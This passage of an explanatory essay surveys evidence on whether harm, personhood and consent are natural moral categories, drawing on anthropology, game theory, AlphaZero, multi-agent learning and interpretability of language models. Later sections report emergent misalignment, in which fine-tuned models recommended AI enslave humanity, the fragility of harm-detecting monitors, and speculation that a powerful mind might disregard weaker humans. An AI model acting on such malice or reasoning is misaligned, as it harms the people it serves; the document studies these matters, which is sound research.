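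The anthropologist Dan Sperber (2016), in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, doubted that the ratings were comparable. "Bad person" and "on purpose" may not mean the same thing in all ten languages. The theft story involved strangers, but nearly all Yasawans know each other, and some find it more acceptable to steal from a tourist resort than from a fellow villager. Sperber also noticed that the Yasawans rated every act in the first set of stories near the middle of the scale, perhaps because they thought this was the proper way to answer.

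Clark Barrett replied that some, much or even all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories. This is a large concession, because the paper's title calls the variation "fundamental". But Sperber's suggestion about the middle of the scale can't explain all the Yasawan results, because the same people distinguished self-defense from an unprovoked attack.

Even if the differences are real, people in different cultures may all have the concept of intention and differ only in when they use it. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, point out that English law often ignores intentions too. A learner driver has to meet the same standard as a qualified one, and someone who breaks a contract is generally liable whatever they meant to do. Conversely, the Turkana of East Africa, who live by herding and cattle raiding, discuss whether a deserter acted out of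 cowardice before they punish him.

Kupfer and colleagues think people consider intentions when doing so does more good than harm. Where a killing could start a feud between families, for example, it may be safer to agree that one man caused another's death than to argue about whether it was murder. If this is right, the variation fits Kulveit's picture of convergence quite well, because societies facing similar pressures would adopt similar rules. The variation also suggests that wrongful injury is less uniform than damage. In the pooled results, participants rated the poisoning as worst for its victims, followed by the theft, the blow and the broken taboo, but societies differed over how much to excuse accidents.

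### Infants and young children

Studies of infants could show which distinctions people make before learning much from their culture. In 2007 the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported an experiment with babies aged six and ten months. The babies watched a wooden shape with eyes struggle up a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it back down. When offered both characters, 26 of the 28 babies reached for the helper. Many people took this as evidence that a preference for helping over hindering comes before language and moral teaching.

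A much larger replication did not find the preference. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same experiment together, analyzed data from 567 infants in 37 laboratories. About 49% chose the helper, as would be expected if they chose at random.

The replication removes the best-known evidence for moral preferences in infancy, but it doesn't show that infants can't tell helping from hindering. A baby might notice the difference without preferring either character, or might prefer one but reach for the nearer toy. Barrett and colleagues cited related work where eight-month-olds seemed to respond to what a character intended as well as what it achieved. That finding now needs a test about as large as the replication.

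The evidence about older children is more substantial. According to Kupfer and colleagues, three-year-olds often blame people equally for accidents and deliberate harm. At four or five, children become less likely to call an accident naughty, but until about seven they still base punishment mainly on the damage. Young children judge an accident more harshly if the person took no care, so three-year-olds may blame people for accidents because they expect them to be careful. Adults between about 60 and 90 also become harsher about accidents, and they too seem to see more negligence in them.

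This sequence fits the idea that damage is easier to learn than wrongful injury. But most of the children were growing up among adults who care a great deal about intentions, so it doesn't show that children on Yasawa would develop in the same order.

### Two centuries of English

Old books and newspapers make it possible to follow the categories through time. Ash, Stammbach and Tobia (2023), in *What is (and was) a person?*, used 475 million words of American English from the 1820s to the 2010s to measure how writers described different beings. For each decade they trained a program that represents every word as a vector, or list of numbers, based on the words that usually appear near it. They averaged the vectors of 20 words about agency, such as "decide", "plan" and "guilty", to get a vector **a**. A being whose word has the vector **e** then has the agency score

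agency = (**e** · **a**) / (|**e**| |**a**|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Experience was measured in the same way, with 20 words such as "pain", "hunger" and "joy".

Ash and colleagues checked the method on modern text by comparing its rankings with 3,181 survey responses. For 31 people and animals, the correlation with human ratings was 0.58 for agency and 0.83 for experience. For a list of 255 items that also included objects such as spoons and bridges, both correlations were only about 0.4.

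In the early nineteenth century, writers associated men more with agency and women more with experience. The gap in agency nearly closed by the late 1800s, opened again between the 1940s and 1960s, and disappeared by the 2010s. The gap in experience was largest between 1870 and 1920 and has narrowed since, but writers still associate women more with experience. Compared with wild animals, domesticated animals also became steadily more associated with experience, especially after 1980, but not with agency.

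These shifts suggest that a culture's views about who has which parts of personhood can change a great deal, and that views about each part can change separately. But they don't show that a writer in the 1820s had the same concepts of agency and experience, because Ash and colleagues chose the word lists that define them. The scores may also have changed for other reasons. For example, more of the modern writers are probably women, and women today do more of the things that the agency words describe.

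The concept of harm may have widened over a shorter period. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that several of psychology's concepts of harm, including abuse, bullying and trauma, had expanded over recent decades to cover milder cases or new kinds of cases. He called this "concept creep". For instance, researchers first used "bullying" mainly for repeated aggression among schoolchildren and later applied it to adults at work.

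A boundary that moves this much within a single lifetime doesn't look natural, though part of the expansion may reflect discovery. If researchers find that emotional neglect damages a child's development, they have a reason to call it harmful even if their values haven't changed. Discovery explains the spread to milder cases less well, because people still have to decide how much distress counts as harm. The center of the concept has also moved far less than its edge, since injuries such as broken bones still count as harm.

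### Asking a model from 1930

A language model trained on old newspapers can answer questions that the newspapers didn't address. Talkie, a model released in 2026, has 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1930, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Other developers have built similar models, such as TimeCapsuleLLM, TypewriterLM and GPT-1900. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 is a poor substitute, because knowledge of later events tends to show up in its answers.

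*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, September 2026) compared Talkie with GPT-5.5, a modern model from OpenAI. Each model completed twelve sentences about moral questions with a verdict and a reason. Their verdicts were opposite on ten.

The researchers chose the questions partly because they were contested, which may make the moral distance look larger than it is. They drew the questions from opinion surveys, and ranked the candidates from one survey by how far public opinion had moved. They warn against treating the twelve questions as a fair sample of moral topics. The procedure may also have increased the contrast, because the researchers restricted GPT-5.5 to two options after it declined to take a side in 94 of 300 trial answers.

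Opposite verdicts also don't show that the models use different categories. The table groups the twelve questions by how they bear on person, harm and consent. The grouping is a rough judgment, and some questions could go in more than one row.

| Questions | What is at issue |
|---|---|
| Abortion | Who counts as a person |
| Euthanasia | Whether death can fail to be a harm, and whether consent to it is enough |
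| Capital punishment, hitting a child who misbehaves | When harm is justified |
| Police permits for buying a gun | How far to go to prevent harm |
| Premarital sex, same-sex relations, interracial marriage, contraception | Whether an act can be wrong when everyone involved agrees to it |
| A married woman's paid work, women in high office, an openly homosexual teacher | Mostly social roles and equal treatment |

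Most of the questions involve at least one of the three categories, but none requires a model to apply a category. A model could support or oppose the death penalty with the same concept of harm. Talkie's reasons are more informative than its verdicts. It called hitting a misbehaving child "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", which accepts one harm to avoid another. It objected to interracial marriage on the grounds that racial differences disturb the harmony of a marriage. Most readers today would reject that claim but would easily recognize it as a claim about bad consequences.

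The two periods may differ more over the category of person. In the experiment, 240 people in the United States and Britain each talked to one of the models. Those who talked to Talkie often asked whether women were equal to men or all races were equal, and some challenged it for endorsing equality in general while judging particular groups by other standards. This resembles the societies that respected property and also owned people, where a familiar principle covered fewer human beings.

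Talkie's answers are also an imperfect guide to what people thought in 1930. People who could write and publish had far more influence on its training data than people who could not. Yakura and colleagues had no surveys on these topics from Talkie's period, so they compared its answers with the earliest surveys taken afterward. Talkie's answers matched the majority view on five of the eight questions for which they used Gallup polls.

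A better test would be to have both models classify cases. In 1930, English and American law generally held that a husband could not rape his wife, on the theory that she had consented to sex with him by marrying. The lawyers who defended this rule used the concept of consent to justify it, but they applied the concept to a woman who was saying no. Researchers could ask each model whether a wife in this situation had consented, then vary the marriage, the refusal and the use of force to find which cases each model classifies as consent. The Talkie release includes a model of the same design trained on modern web text, so researchers could avoid comparing a small model with a much larger one.

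## Would minds without human data need these categories?

Every culture that anthropologists have studied is human, and language models learn from human writing. Animals, players in mathematical games and programs that teach themselves are a better test of whether other kinds of mind would need these categories, because they did not get the categories from us.

### The conscience of a bee

Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man, and Selection in Relation to Sex* (1871), imagined people raised under exactly the same conditions as hive bees. He thought unmarried women would consider it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees do, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

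Darwin still expected these people to have a conscience, because he thought any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably develop one if its intellect came close to ours. Such an animal feels sympathy for members of its own group and wants to help them. Once it can remember its past clearly, it regrets the times when a brief desire such as hunger won out over this more lasting instinct. Language then lets the community tell its members what it expects of them, and habit makes them more obedient. A community that develops this way could still expect its members to kill their brothers.

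The religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked Darwin for making the brutality of bees moral, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project. Her complaint was about which acts such beings would approve of, not which concepts they would have. A woman with a duty to kill her brothers has to tell brothers from sisters and know what will kill them, so she needs a concept of bodily damage. She may have no idea that killing a brother wrongs him, or she may have that idea but not apply it to brothers, just as some societies that respected property let people own slaves. Darwin's example doesn't settle which, because he described only what these people would do and feel.

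Life in a hive might change the concept of a person more than the concept of harm. Honeybee workers mostly leave reproduction to the queen, and a worker that stings a mammal usually dies. The number of workers in a colony helps predict whether it will survive the winter, but it hardly matters which workers they are. An intelligent bee might therefore think of the colony much as we think of a person, as something that has goals and can be injured by others. Its concept of harm could then rarely apply to individual bees.

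### Choosing partners

Darwin started from sympathy, but a learner might also need moral categories for a more self-interested reason. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, argue that human fairness evolved because people could choose whom to work with. People avoided partners who took too much and exploited those who took too little.

Suppose Mia spends three days on a fish trap, Tom spends one, and the catch provides 16 meals. If they split it equally, Mia gets 8 meals for three days' work. In the same three days, she could take Tom's role in three other partnerships and get 24 meals. A split of 12 and 4 gives each of them 4 meals per day of work, so neither has a reason to prefer the other's role. Baumard and colleagues think this is why people expect rewards to be proportional to contributions.

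To do well in such a market, an agent has to track who contributed what, who took what and what the terms were. It also has some reason to track whether its partners joined willingly, since a partner who had no choice may leave at the first opportunity. Joining willingly is similar to consenting, and it matters even to agents with very unusual goals. Suppose one society wants only to make paperclips and another only to make staples. Both would probably discourage theft and forced labor if these made production less reliable.

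However, partner choice can work with much simpler concepts. Cleaner fish eat parasites off the skin of larger fish, called clients, but sometimes cheat by eating the client's mucus instead. A client that notices this swims off to another cleaner. Clients also watch how cleaners treat other fish, and cleaners behave better when a potential client is nearby. As Baumard and colleagues point out, the client is indifferent to what happens to the cheat. It needs only some measure of how good a partner each cleaner is, without any idea that the cheat has wronged it.

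Humans also need to judge each other's motives, because someone who is honest only when it benefits them will cheat when nobody is looking. Baumard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a hospital administrator choosing between saving a boy's life and saving $1 million. People approved most of an administrator who chose the boy quickly. When the choice was between two boys, they preferred an administrator who decided slowly. They apparently treated hesitation as evidence of what the administrator cared about. A self-interested agent would also find such evidence useful, and Baumard and colleagues note that sociopaths can be very skilled at dealing with people.

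The theory is less successful at explaining why anyone would have duties to those who make poor partners. Warneken's commentary on the paper, *From partner choice to equity*, suggests that an essential part of human fairness is setting merit aside to help people in need. A learner whose concept of a person came entirely from choosing partners might include corporations but exclude infants, who contribute nothing to the fish trap.

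### Who was here first?

Agents also come into conflict over things they can't share. The biologist John Maynard Smith studied such conflicts with a game in which two equally strong animals want the same resource, here worth 4 points. A "hawk" always fights, and a "dove" backs down if the other animal fights. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 4 points or losing 6 through injury, for an average of −1. When two doves meet, each gets the resource half the time, for an average of 2.

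A player using a third strategy, called bourgeois, fights for the resource if it arrived first and backs down if it arrived second. A player using the reverse strategy gives up what it has and fights for what others have. The table shows the average score for each strategy if every player is equally likely to arrive first or second.

| Strategy | Against hawk | Against dove | Against bourgeois | Against reverse |
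|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bourgeois | −0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Reverse | −0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |

If there are only hawks and doves, the population settles at two-thirds hawks, where both strategies average 0.67. A single bourgeois player that joins them also averages 0.67. But as bourgeois players become more common, they meet each other more often and avoid fighting, so they average more than hawks and doves. Once everyone is bourgeois, each player averages 2, and a hawk that joins them gets only 1.5. Respect for possession can therefore spread and persist without language, police or any belief about what the possessor deserves.

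The same is true of the reverse strategy. When everyone uses it, each player again averages 2, while a bourgeois player who joins gets 0.5. If the two strategies compete, the one that starts with more than half the population takes over. In practice, resources keep changing hands under the reverse strategy, a disadvantage the game leaves out.

Both rules seem to have rough parallels in nature. In 1978 the biologist Nicholas Davies reported that when male speckled wood butterflies competed for a patch of sunlight, the one already there always won. Later researchers suggested that the resident may win because sitting in the sun has warmed him, in which case he isn't following a convention. Among some Mexican social spiders, by contrast, an occupant often leaves its hiding place when another spider runs in.

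Even animals that share a convention may not have the concept of a norm. The article *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* discusses female fruit flies that see another female mate with a male of a certain color and then prefer males of that color. The preference spreads until it becomes a local tradition, but it is doubtful that a fly with a different preference has broken a rule.

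An outside observer would need to know who arrived first to predict these contests, whichever convention the players followed. So learners might converge on the concept of prior possession even if they did not converge on a rule about it. Possession is much less than a right, since a squatter can possess a place without having a right to it. The game supports the idea that agents notice boundaries, but it has no move for letting someone in, so it offers little evidence about when they would treat permission as valid.

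### Chess without human teachers

DeepMind's program AlphaZero is a useful test because it learned chess only by playing against itself. If it has the same concepts as human players, it can't have copied them from human games.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for these concepts in the network's internal activity. They used positions from 100,000 human games and scored each for many concepts, such as whether a player had both bishops or was threatening checkmate. For each concept, they then looked for a weighted sum of a layer's activations that predicted the score:

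predicted score = **w** · **z** + b

Here **z** is the list of activations, and **w** and b are numbers chosen to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The researchers favored sums that used only a small share of the activations, so that the method would find what the network had already computed rather than compute it itself.

Many concepts became much easier to predict as AlphaZero trained, and a second training run gave very similar results. One of these concepts was the overall evaluation of a position by Stockfish 8, a chess program whose scoring rules people had written. From the tenth layer on, the weighted sums explained more than 75% of the variation in this evaluation. AlphaZero also seemed to learn simple concepts before subtle ones. Early in training, its estimate of who would win depended mainly on the value of the pieces, and king safety became important much later.

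Some human concepts, especially ones about pawns, barely showed up. Sometimes AlphaZero and Stockfish seemed to disagree. In the 12 positions where the prediction overestimated White's position the most, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's score left this out because a separate part of the program looks ahead during exchanges, whereas AlphaZero's network has to account for some of it.

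AlphaZero may not use every concept that can be predicted from its activations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues partly addressed this problem by strengthening the activation pattern for a strategic concept. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles that required the concept.

They also searched for concepts that human players lacked. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from ones it rejected. They kept only patterns that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero and that AlphaZero's games represented better than human games did. Then they showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated some of these concepts, along with AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new positions.

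| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero's move before | Matched it afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The study was small, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and no comparison group practiced on ordinary puzzles. But the grandmasters' comments suggest they understood many of the ideas and found some new. In one position, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move that would make a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Players already knew about provoking pawn moves and sacrificing queens, but the combination was unusual. Schut and colleagues suspect AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it treats a concept as relevant. People learn rules such as getting the king to safety early, and AlphaZero seems to follow them less strictly.

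This is fairly strong evidence that a learner can form human concepts without human data. A mind that formed moral concepts this way might have recognizable ideas of injury and agreement but combine them in ways that surprised us. However, AlphaZero and human players share the rules of chess, the goal of checkmate, and feedback when they lose. Morality has no similarly agreed goal. The result therefore applies better to damage, which matters for almost any goal an animal has, than to valid consent.

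### Learning what gets punished

Programs that interact with other programs are a closer match for moral life. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) put groups of eight learning agents in a simple world with 24 kinds of berry. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one kind was poisonous. The poison had no effect for 100 time steps, after which every berry the agent ate was worth only 1 point. Because of the delay, agents on their own never learned to avoid the poison.

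In a second version of the game, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. The other agents saw an agent that ate one change color, and any agent that zapped it gained 15 points while the offender lost 35. Zapping an innocent agent cost the attacker 20 points. The agents first learned to punish offenders and then learned to avoid the berry. A third version also made a harmless berry taboo. This "silly rule" gave the agents more practice at punishing, and they became better at avoiding the poison. For a while the group also earned more in total, but this advantage disappeared later in training.

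The agents could not tell the useful rule from the silly one. They needed to know which berries would get them zapped, and these included a harmless berry as well as the poisonous one. Köster and colleagues compare this with the custom in some Latin American communities of adding ash to maize as it cooks. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a serious disease, but people generally explain the custom as tradition. A society can therefore protect its members from a harm that none of them has a concept of. Its members may also agree completely about what is forbidden even though only some of it is harmful.

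Köster and colleagues acknowledge that their agents did not invent the taboos, which were part of the game. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents could see every punishment in the group and used this record to predict which behavior the group would disapprove of. Small patterns that arose by chance early in training then snowballed into norms. These norms helped the agents cooperate and earn more, but a group could end up with a norm that was worse than the alternatives, much as a population in Maynard Smith's game can settle on either rule about possession.

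But Vinitsky and colleagues designed their agents to classify behavior as approved or disapproved and gave them a motive to punish what the group disapproved of. The experiment therefore shows how agents can learn which behaviors belong in a moral category they already have, but not that they would form the category themselves.

Agents sometimes arrive at a human arrangement with less help. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study in which agents had to keep a river clean. They took turns, as human players did, though they could have divided the river into territories. To take turns, agents must respond in some way to who has done their share, though a simple habit might be enough in a world this small.

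### Is niceness unnatural?

In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), the AI researcher Nate Soares argued that even if cooperation favors kindness, another mind that faced similar pressures would probably not develop human kindness, whose details depend on our ancestors' surroundings and on how our brains work. Empathy, for example, may have been an easy way for one human brain to model another very similar one. An AI built differently could predict people without feeling anything on their behalf. Soares also thought that any kindness the AI did acquire might not survive once it began to examine its motives and resolve conflicts between them.

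This is mainly an argument about what an AI would care about. One reply is that the things people value, such as their friends' health, could be natural abstractions even if human values themselves are not. Another is that an AI living among people would form a concept of human kindness whether or not it was kind itself, much as aliens who dealt with humans would soon need to represent the exact shape of a human body.

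Soares's point about brains may still apply to some of these concepts. If people understand another person's pain partly by using the systems that produce their own, a mind without pain might form a somewhat different concept of it. It could learn which injuries make people cry out and still classify cases with no outward signs of pain differently than we do.

A more serious difficulty for the argument from cooperation is that it assumes agents of roughly equal power. In Maynard Smith's game, suppose one player wins a share w of its fights. If it attacks a possessor who fights back, its average score is

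4w − 6(1 − w) = 10w − 6

For an equal match, w is 0.5 and the attacker loses 1 point on average, so it does better to back down. Above w = 0.6, the attacker gains on average. A player that wins 90% of its fights gains 3 points on average by attacking, while the possessor loses 5 by resisting and would do better to run away. Partner choice doesn't protect the weaker player here either. Baumard and colleagues point out that people with nowhere else to go may have to accept very unfair terms, and that a power struggle is likely to decide who gets what. A mind that could do everything for itself would not need such people as partners at all.

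A mind without human data might still need these concepts to predict people, as a conqueror needs to know which insults will start a revolt. But this need weakens as the mind grows more powerful relative to people, because their reactions make less difference to its plans.

There could be several powerful minds, though, and they would have to deal with each other. They would have the same reasons as Mia and Tom to track contributions and agreements, and perhaps to ask permission before using each other's resources. But these reasons would apply only to minds that could refuse or retaliate. If their concept of a person came from these dealings alone, it might not include humans.

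## What have language models learned about these categories?

All the evidence in this section concerns models trained on human text. AlphaZero could not have copied its chess concepts from people, but a language model is trained on a great many sentences in which people call things cruel, fair or harmful, and it would be surprising if it learned nothing from them. Researchers can test whether a model stores a moral concept compactly or only as a set of verbal habits, and whether its behavior depends on what it stores.

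### Directions for care and loyalty

Moral foundations theory, a popular theory in psychology, holds that people's moral judgments draw on several separate concerns. The usual list is care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and some versions add liberty. The theory places harm under care, as its violation, but doesn't list person or consent.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five concerns in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models, which had only learned to predict the next word in a text. The other seven were the same models after post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably.

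For each foundation, the researchers assembled about 200 short scenarios in which someone violates it, and another set in which someone merely breaks a social convention. They recorded a model's activations at the end of each scenario. To get a direction for care, they subtracted one average from another:

**v** = average over care scenarios − average over the other scenarios

With **v** scaled to length 1, the score for any new text with activations **h** is **v** · **h**. A high score means the text affects the model in something like the way violations of care do.

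They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled with a single foundation, giving the models the posts without the labels. In every base model and for every foundation, posts with the matching label scored higher on average than the comparison posts. The gap was between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations, measured at the layer where the two groups separated best. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a matching post outscores a comparison post about 55% of the time at the bottom of that range and about 69% at the top, compared with 50% by chance. The directions therefore pick up something that people also notice, but they are far from reproducing human labels.

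The base models already had these directions, so post-training did not create them. It did change their strength, but the effect varied. After post-training, the direction for care separated posts more sharply in the smaller Llama model, while all five directions separated them less well in the smallest Qwen model.

Yu and colleagues then checked whether the models use the directions. While a model answered a standard questionnaire about moral values, they added a multiple of **v** to its activations:

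**h′** = **h** + α**v**

A positive α made the model's answers give more weight to the matching foundation, and a negative α made them give it less. The change was roughly proportional to α in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. Usama and Chang had found that models made little use of their shared information about correctness, but these moral directions clearly affect what a model says. The experiment is less informative about what a model would do, because a questionnaire about suffering and loyalty uses much the same vocabulary as the scenarios that defined the directions.

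The researchers also broke some directions into smaller features. In one Llama model, the features for care fell into distinct groups, including one for physical suffering and another for emotional distress. This suggests that the model had learned more than a single idea of "bad for someone". The distinction resembles the one between injuring someone's body and insulting them.

### One moral concept or several?

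Some psychologists think that every moral judgment comes down to perceived harm. Yu and colleagues argue that the separate directions in language models are evidence against this view. However, they defined the directions partly by contrasting the moral foundations with each other, which tends to make the directions more distinct.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) avoided this problem by pairing each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. For each of six foundations, a simple classifier learned from 32 such pairs to tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones, and its weights gave a direction. The study covered three base models from the research institute Ai2.

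In the smallest model, the average cosine similarity between the foundations' directions was about 0.26. If the six directions share one component and are otherwise unrelated, that component makes up about 26% of each direction's squared length. The same method applied to six non-moral distinctions, such as past and present tense, gave an average of 0.013. So the model seems to represent both that a sentence is morally loaded and what kind of moral matter it concerns. But moral sentences are usually more emotional than neutral ones, and the study did not control for emotion, so the shared component may respond to emotion instead.

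This structure appeared early in training.

| Training steps | Average similarity between foundations | Accuracy of the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96% to 98% |

A distinction that a model forms within a few thousand training steps is presumably quite useful for predicting human text, but it may not be central to how the model's activations are organized. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped the activations for moral sentences without using the labels, the groups barely matched the moral foundations. The best match scored 0.032 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on labeled examples can detect loyalty in the activations, but loyalty is not one of the main ways they differ.

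The directions also depend heavily on the examples used to compute them. Directions computed from an independent set of scenarios had similarities of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the originals. Two random directions in a model of that size would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the agreement is not due to chance, but two good samples of disloyal acts should give nearly the same direction if both identify disloyalty. The similarities may be low partly because the second set had only five scenarios for each foundation.

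Moral foundations theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, will cluster together, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind groups, will form a second cluster. The models showed no sign of this. Care was most often close to sanctity, perhaps because both involve protecting something vulnerable. The test was weak because six foundations can be divided into two sets of three in only ten ways, so a perfect result would occur by chance one time in ten.

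Dilemmas are a harder test, because a model has to represent two concerns at once. In one scenario, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony. The directions for care and authority together accounted for only a small part of the direction for such conflicts. Across all kinds of dilemma, the two foundations involved accounted for about 12% on average, compared with 4% for pairs of foundations that were not involved. Much of the rest may come from the dilemmas reading like stories, unlike the original sentences.

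### Do harm detectors detect harm?

Harm has received more attention than the other categories because companies want to stop people from using models to cause it. One method is to train a detector on a model's internal activity. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports detectors for one Llama model with F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three collections of harmful and harmless material. F1 falls when a detector misses harmful material or raises a false alarm. The study concludes that the model already contains the information needed for safety decisions, in a form that a simple classifier can read.

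*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had given reasons to doubt this a year earlier. Its detectors were right more than 98% of the time on new examples from the collections they were trained on, but they mostly failed on other collections of harmful requests. One detector that scored 99.4% on familiar material caught none of the requests in one unfamiliar collection and 1.2% of those in another.

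The researchers suspected that the detectors had learned how harmful requests are usually phrased. To check, they had a language model replace only the dangerous part of each request, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The detectors still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests. When the researchers reworded the same requests, the false alarms mostly stopped. The detectors also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about how to kill a Python process (a running program). A method that only counted words did nearly as well as the detectors on familiar material.

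This resembles the problem with green and grue. Many rules separate a given set of harmful requests from a given set of harmless ones, and the examples don't determine whether a detector learns the rule its designers had in mind. The failures are stronger evidence about the detectors than about the models, which might have a good concept of harm that the training examples did not single out.

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tried to isolate harmfulness from topic by using pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. For example, someone adapting malware for an attack uses many of the same technical terms as someone analyzing it afterward. Schwarz took detectors for five models, trained on ordinary collections of harmful and harmless requests, and applied them unchanged to 70 pairs.

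| | Ordinary requests | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 94% to 98% | 94% to 100% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 0% to 1% | 69% to 99% |

The detectors had apparently learned to recognize dangerous subjects rather than harmful requests. The harmful request still scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of the pairs, but no single cutoff separated the two kinds of request well.

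Detectors trained on matched pairs did much better. Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one, they scored the harmful one higher at least 98% of the time, and they still did well on other collections of pairs. But a method that only counted words reached about 95% after training on the same pairs, and the models' internal activity added nothing measurable to what could be learned from the text alone. The information needed to tell the requests apart is available to a model, but these results don't establish that the model had organized it into a concept.

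*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (NeurIPS 2025) offers better evidence that language models have learned a concept of harm, because the researchers changed the models' internal activity instead of only reading it. Shifting that activity in one direction led a model to interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Shifting it in another direction tended to make the model refuse without changing its judgment of whether the instruction was harmful. A model can therefore classify a request as harmful and still help, so having the concept of harm does not ensure that a model will act to avoid it.

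### Why bad behavior spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It suggests that models connect very different kinds of bad conduct.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated the cause in a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference. A model that trains on bad medical advice could simply learn to give bad medical advice. The researchers found that models can learn this narrow habit if training also penalizes them for changing their answers on other subjects:

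loss = error on the harmful examples + λ × change in answers on other subjects

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the models tended to misbehave broadly. The researchers compared the narrow solution with the general one on efficiency and stability. They measured efficiency by how well each solution fitted the harmful examples for a given amount of change to the model, and stability by how much worse it fitted after they disturbed it slightly. The general solution did better on both. They also found that models trained on different kinds of harmful data ended up with much the same internal direction for general misbehavior.

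The general rule "give bad answers" is shorter than "give bad answers about medicine and good answers about everything else", even though it changes much behavior that the examples didn't cover. If the model already represents badness, training only has to strengthen that representation, whereas the narrow rule also needs an exception for every other subject.

That would fit the idea of a compact category of bad conduct that covers dangerous advice, sabotage and cruelty. But the model may have learned a type of character instead. Human writing is full of villains, and a villain who poisons someone can be expected to lie too. On this account, the harmful examples lead the model to imitate a villain, including the villain's other habits.

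The wish to enslave humanity favors the second explanation, because a real doctor who gives bad advice is usually careless or out of date rather than malicious. A more direct test would train a model on harmful advice from people who obviously mean well, such as a doctor who trusts an old textbook. If the model has connected harmful acts with each other, its other advice should get worse too. If it has learned to act like a villain, it should show much less malice after this training, because nothing in these examples suggests a villain.

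Both explanations involve something compact, and both depend on human text. The general solution is efficient for a network already trained on millions of human judgments and stories. This experiment did not test whether it would also be efficient for a network without that training.

### Do more capable models agree with people more?

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that models agreed with people less as they improved. If good and bad conduct are natural abstractions that people have more or less found, one might expect them to agree more. Kirgis asked 21 models to rate 116 short scenarios from 0, "not at all wrong", to 4, "extremely wrong", and compared the answers with those of a representative sample of Americans. The scenarios included a student copying a classmate's exam answers and an employee joking with competitors about his company's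 bad year.

The models ranked the types of violation roughly as people did. But they tended to judge violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings than the smaller ones.

Kirgis calls these results preliminary. They come from a small number of questions and one human survey, and the newest models in the study are now well behind the best. It is also unclear from the study whether the differences came from the text the models learned from or from post-training. Models from the same company resembled each other, which suggests that post-training caused the differences. For instance, a company that rewards honesty may make its models less sympathetic to loyalty when the two conflict.

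A model's judgments can also differ from people's on how wrong something is but match on which category it belongs to. A model can classify the employee as disloyal but rate the disloyalty as less wrong than most Americans do. This resembles the unsettled result about models in general, that different models may place the same items close together but at different distances.

Changing the details of a case reveals more about the concept behind a verdict. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do some good. It varied the dilemmas by making the benefits more explicit, describing the suffering more vividly, or replacing a stranger with someone close to the person deciding. For example, a law-abiding person who would not smuggle medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child.

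Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, and so did the 132 people who answered a smaller survey of 20 dilemmas. People responded most when the case involved someone close, which made them about 12 percentage points more likely to choose breaking the rule, compared with about 8 points for explicit benefits. Most of the models responded most to explicit benefits.

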